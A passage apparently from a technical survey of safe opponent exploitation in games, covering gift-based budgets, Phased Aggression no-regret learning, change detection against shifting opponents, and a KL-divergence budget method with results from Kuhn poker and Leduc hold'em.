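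This lets the agent exploit its opponent even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose it starts by playing rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Its worst-case payoff is −0.1, against an opponent who always plays paper. Each time the opponent plays rock, the agent earns 0 on average and adds 0.1 to its budget. Each time the opponent plays scissors, it adds 0.2. Even against a perfect opponent, who plays uniformly at random, the budget grows by 0.1 a round on average and reaches the 0.9 needed for a full best response after about nine rounds.

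The budget comes from a weaker guarantee, similar to OX-Search's adaptation safety, that exploiting the opponent only won't make the agent's worst case worse than it already was. An agent with this starting strategy may therefore lose 80 points over 800 rounds without violating the guarantee. A worse starting strategy also gives the agent a larger budget, which is an odd incentive.

Jeary and Turrini suggest that the same idea could work with more than two players, since it doesn't depend on the game value. They also present the method as suitable for large games, but it has to compute $v'$, the exploitability of the best response, and the value of each gift, and each of these requires finding a best response to the agent. Game size therefore limits an exact guarantee in the same way that it limits checking each counter-strategy before playing it.

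### Starting with a small stake

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent risk a small fixed amount even if the opponent never gives it a gift. The comparison below covers this method and the two usual approaches in a symmetric zero-sum game lasting $T$ rounds, where the players have the same options and the game value is 0.

| Approach | Largest expected loss over the match | Expected gain from a fixed, exploitable opponent |
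|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | Can be 0 |
| Ordinary no-regret learning | Grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$ | Grows in proportion to $T$ |
| Müller and colleagues' method | A constant | Grows in proportion to $T$ |

A no-regret algorithm learns to do nearly as well as the best single strategy in hindsight. Müller and colleagues combine one with an equilibrium strategy, using a scheme called Phased Aggression from earlier work:

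1. Play the equilibrium strategy with probability $1-\alpha$ and a learned strategy with probability $\alpha$, starting with a very small $\alpha=1/R$.
2. After each round, estimate what every action would have paid. The agent sees only the payoff of the action it chose, so it divides the cost of that action by the action's probability and counts the others as zero. These estimates are correct on average.
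3. Shift the learned strategy towards actions that look better.
4. If some fixed strategy appears to have beaten the equilibrium strategy by more than $2R$ since the phase began, double $\alpha$ and restart the learning.
5. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, play only the learned strategy for the rest of the match.

The number $R$ is an upper limit on how much the learning algorithm can lose compared with any fixed strategy. It grows with $\sqrt T$.

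In the first phase, the agent plays the learned strategy with probability $1/R$, so it can lose at most about $R\times 1/R=1$ compared with equilibrium play. It leaves the phase only after gaining at least 1. The second phase risks 2 and must gain 2, the third risks 4 and must gain 4, and so on. If the opponent stops being exploitable in phase $n$, the agent's loss is at most

$$2^{n-1}-\left(1+2+\dots+2^{n-2}\right)=1.$$

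This is how the method works in rock-paper-scissors, which has no gifts. The first unit of risk serves the same purpose as the fumble in the earlier example, except that the agent supplies it and may lose it. The agent then uses what it gains by exploiting the opponent to cover larger risks. Luck alone does not count as a gain, because the agent compares its strategy with equilibrium play on the same observed result, and the difference is zero while the two strategies are identical.

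The limit of 1 assumes costs between 0 and 1. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, the agent can expect to lose at most 2 points over the whole match, however long it lasts. The guarantee covers only this total, so in the last phase the agent may play a strategy with an exploitability of 1 and never return to equilibrium. A new opponent trained against a frozen copy of the agent, like the second exploiter in the robot experiments, would then beat it easily.

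#### What the guarantee requires

The equilibrium strategy must play every action with some minimum probability $\delta$, because the agent can learn what an action earns only by trying it, and trying an action that equilibrium play avoids may lead to large losses. Earlier work had shown that if the safe strategy always plays the same action, an agent can't have both a constant loss and a good result against every alternative. If equilibrium play avoids some actions, the agent can restrict itself to the others. This keeps the loss constant, but the agent can no longer exploit mistakes that it could exploit only with the excluded actions.

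The promised gain also depends on the opponent not responding to the agent's play. An opponent who returns to equilibrium as soon as the agent starts exploiting them can keep the gain small, though they still can't make the agent lose more than the constant.

The agent must know the length of the match in advance, and the gain can take a long time to appear. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, the theorem's settings make $R$ about 445 and each phase about 1,780 rounds long. By the end, the agent is only in its sixth phase, where it plays the learned strategy 7% of the time. It earns at most about 200 points, while always playing paper would earn 10,000. In a match of a million rounds, it would finish the cautious phases after about 230,000 rounds and play the learned strategy for the rest.

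Some delay is unavoidable. Müller and colleagues prove that any agent limited to a constant loss must, in some games, fall short of the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{T/\delta}$.

#### Kuhn poker

Müller and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker over 1,000 rounds and averaged the results of five runs. They compared it with the equilibrium strategy and with online mirror descent, a standard no-regret algorithm. The equilibrium strategy leaves out some actions in this game, so their agent used only the rest, which gives $\delta=1/3$.

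Neither their agent nor the equilibrium strategy lost money on average to any of the three methods, and both won a lot from online mirror descent. The equilibrium strategy gained nothing against an opponent who played at equilibrium except for always betting with a jack. Their agent gained little against this opponent at first, then began to win at a nearly optimal rate. Online mirror descent eventually won at the same rate, but it lost money while it was learning.

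The advantage depended on how far the opponent strayed from equilibrium. Against an opponent who played randomly in 5% of rounds and at equilibrium otherwise, online mirror descent lost money throughout, while the paper's agent won steadily. When the opponent played randomly half the time, online mirror descent ended up ahead because it could use actions that the paper's agent had excluded.

These results support the theory, but the experiments appear to have used less cautious settings than those in the theorem. With the theorem's constants, the agent could not have left its first phase within 1,000 rounds. The exploitable opponents also used fixed strategies, so the tests provide little evidence about gains against an opponent who adapts.

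### Following an opponent who changes

A guarantee measured relative to the best fixed strategy is weak when the opponent changes. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock for the first third of a match, paper for the second and scissors for the last. Every fixed strategy averages 0 over the match, so Müller and colleagues' method is not guaranteed any gain, even though an agent that noticed each change could win nearly every round.

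In 2021, Zheng Tian and colleagues studied how to exploit changing opponents safely, modelling the opponent's behaviour as a series of switches between policies. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can't see its opponent's actions. It compares the agent's reward with the value of a restricted game in which the opponent can use only the policies it has played.

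If a rock-paper-scissors opponent has only played all rock or all paper, this value is 1/3 per round. The agent can guarantee it by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Against a fixed opponent, the value is what a best response would earn. As the opponent's policies become more varied, the value falls towards the ordinary game value.

Their algorithm restarts its learning when it detects a change in the opponent's policy. Over $K$ episodes in which the opponent changes policy $L$ times, the agent's shortfall grows no faster than about $\sqrt{LK}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the opponent changes very often, a second bound limits the growth to about $K^{2/3}$. So the agent can exploit an opponent who changes occasionally, but its possible loss still grows with the length of the match.

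### A budget for departing from a reference strategy

SafeAdapt-Poker, published by Hu and colleagues in October 2026, combines change detection with a budget for the whole session. The budget limits how far the agent's play can depart from a fixed reference strategy, which in Leduc hold'em is an approximate equilibrium. The cost of playing $\pi_t$ instead of the reference $\pi_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and the session total must stay within $B$:

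$$\sum_t \text{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0)\le B.$$

Before each decision, the agent works as follows:

1. Compare the opponent's recent action frequencies with its longer-term ones. If they differ too much, play the reference strategy and restart the short-term record.
2. Otherwise, consider several mixtures of the reference strategy and an exploitative one.
3. Reject any mixture that costs more than the remaining budget, or that a risk model considers too likely to lose more than a set amount.
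4. For each remaining mixture, estimate the immediate gain and subtract the future gain that the agent would give up by spending the budget now.
5. Play the mixture with the highest result and deduct its divergence from the budget.

Playing the reference strategy uses none of the budget and is always an option. The budget never refills, even if the opponent makes damaging mistakes, whereas a gift-based budget grows when the opponent makes them.

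In the fourth step, a learned model $V$ estimates how much the agent can still earn with a given budget. If $B_t$ remains and a mixture costs $c$, the price of playing it is

$$V(B_t)-V(B_t-c).$$

Hu and colleagues trained the model on simulated pairs of continuations with the same cards and opponent but different remaining budgets. The agent learns to pass up a small gain early in a session if it expects better opportunities later.

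#### Results in Leduc hold'em

The table compares SafeAdapt-Poker with other methods. Hu and colleagues ran all of them against opponents that were not in the training data. Gains and losses are relative to the reference strategy.

| Ego-agent | Average gain, weak opponents | Change against worst opponent | Measured exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.0163 |
| Best response to the model | +0.1102 | −0.1846 | 0.1564 |
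| Restricted Nash response | +0.0412 | −0.0417 | 0.0576 |
| Data-biased response | +0.0493 | −0.0539 | 0.0642 |
| OX-Search | +0.0593 | −0.0298 | 0.0414 |
| StratFormer | +0.0664 | −0.0448 | 0.0516 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.0718 | −0.0126 | 0.0264 |

SafeAdapt-Poker had the highest gain apart from the plain best response, and the smallest loss of any adapting agent. The comparison is incomplete, because the table gives only one pin probability for each restricted method, and changing that probability can trade gain for safety.

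A larger session budget increased both the agent's gain and its worst-case loss. With a very small budget, the agent gained 0.0258 and did 0.0047 worse than the reference strategy against the worst opponent. With a large budget, it gained 0.0754 and did 0.0196 worse. Removing the limit raised the gain to 0.1037, but the worst result fell to −0.0915.

To test the model of future opportunities, Hu and colleagues designed sessions with frequent small opportunities early on and rarer, more valuable ones later. The full method still had enough budget for 78.4% of the valuable decisions, compared with 63.2% for a myopic version that ignored future value. The full method gained 0.0698 over the session, compared with 0.0593 for the myopic version and 0.0837 for an allocator with access to hidden information.

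The size of this advantage is uncertain. In a separate test, what appears to be the same myopic version had enough budget for only 52.9% of the valuable decisions. The advantage also depends on when the valuable opportunities come. The full method gained 0.0303 more than the myopic one when they came late, but only 0.0037 more when they came early.

#### Four kinds of opponent change

Hu and colleagues then tested opponents who changed their behaviour during the session. One switched suddenly from tight play (few hands) to loose play (many hands), and another from aggressive to passive. A third drifted over 20 to 40 hands. The fourth encouraged the agent to adapt to it, then changed how it played.

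They counted how many hands the agent took to reliably do better than the reference strategy again. In the table, regret is the shortfall after the change, and detection is the probability that the detector scores a changed case higher than an unchanged one.

| Change | Regret, SafeAdapt-Poker | Regret, OX-Search | Hands to recover, SafeAdapt-Poker | Hands to recover, OX-Search | Detection, SafeAdapt-Poker |
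|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight to loose | 0.0437 | 0.0706 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 0.884 |
| Aggressive to passive | 0.0494 | 0.0765 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 0.871 |
| Gradual drift | 0.0332 | 0.0569 | 8.1 | 15.3 | 0.856 |
| Bait-and-switch | 0.0578 | 0.0963 | 11.9 | 22.5 | 0.902 |

SafeAdapt-Poker recovered about twice as fast as OX-Search in every case. An agent relying on simple action counts took 24 to 42 hands to recover. Removing the change detector slowed SafeAdapt-Poker's recovery in the main test from 8.9 hands to 24.9 and worsened its worst-opponent result from −0.0126 to −0.0358.

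Comparing recent play with older play avoids the slowness of StratFormer's frequencies to reflect a change. But the detector uses only public actions, so it could miss an opponent who changes which hands it folds without changing how often it folds.

The risk model was also less reliable after the opponent changed. The average loss from deviations that it accepted rose from 0.0119 against a stationary opponent to 0.0251 under bait-and-switch. Bait-and-switch was the hardest of the four tests, but Hu and colleagues fixed the time of the switch in advance, whereas a real opponent setting a trap could watch the agent and switch when it was most exposed.

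### Why a divergence budget is a poor limit on exploitability

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the agent's action probabilities change, not how much an opponent can win from the change. In rock-paper-scissors, a restricted response might play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, while a plain mixture might play paper with probability 0.7 and otherwise pick uniformly among all three moves. Both have a divergence of about 0.46 from uniform play, so they use about the same amount of the budget, but the restricted response has an exploitability of 0.33 and the mixture 0.70.

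In poker, the loss also depends on the size of the pot. A small change in how often the agent folds strong hands in large pots could lose it far more chips than a large change in how it plays small pots.

Hu and colleagues do prove a limit. If every session's return lies between $-U$ and $U$, the agent's expected return differs from that of the reference strategy, against the same opponent, by at most

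$$U\sqrt{2B}.$$

This holds for any opponent, so together with the reference strategy's exploitability it gives a worst-case bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful. A player can lose at most 13 chips in a hand of Leduc hold'em. With a session budget of 0.04, one of the values used, the agent could average about 3.7 chips a hand less than the reference strategy, which is about 25 times the limit of 0.15 used to check individual counter-strategies.

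The worst-opponent result of −0.0126 isn't a worst-case bound either, because it covers only a chosen set of opponents.

Hu and colleagues therefore measure exploitability separately. They freeze the agent's memory, remaining budget and other internal settings at points chosen in advance, then compute exact best responses. The StratFormer and AlphaExploitem studies did not include this test. By this measure, adapting raised exploitability from 0.0163 to 0.0264, an increase of about 60%.

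That increase is small in absolute terms and is better evidence of safety than the results against selected opponents. But the researchers measured it only in internal states they chose. An opponent who can influence the agent's memory over many hands might move the agent into a more exploitable state.

Exact exploitability was not feasible to calculate in an abstracted version of no-limit hold'em, so it was estimated with local best response, a search that looks for profitable replies without solving the whole game. The search won 34.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand from SafeAdapt-Poker and 42.6 from the reference strategy. Adapting seems to have made the agent safer, the opposite of the exact result in Leduc hold'em. But the search gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and it may have missed more of the adapted agent's weaknesses than the reference strategy's.
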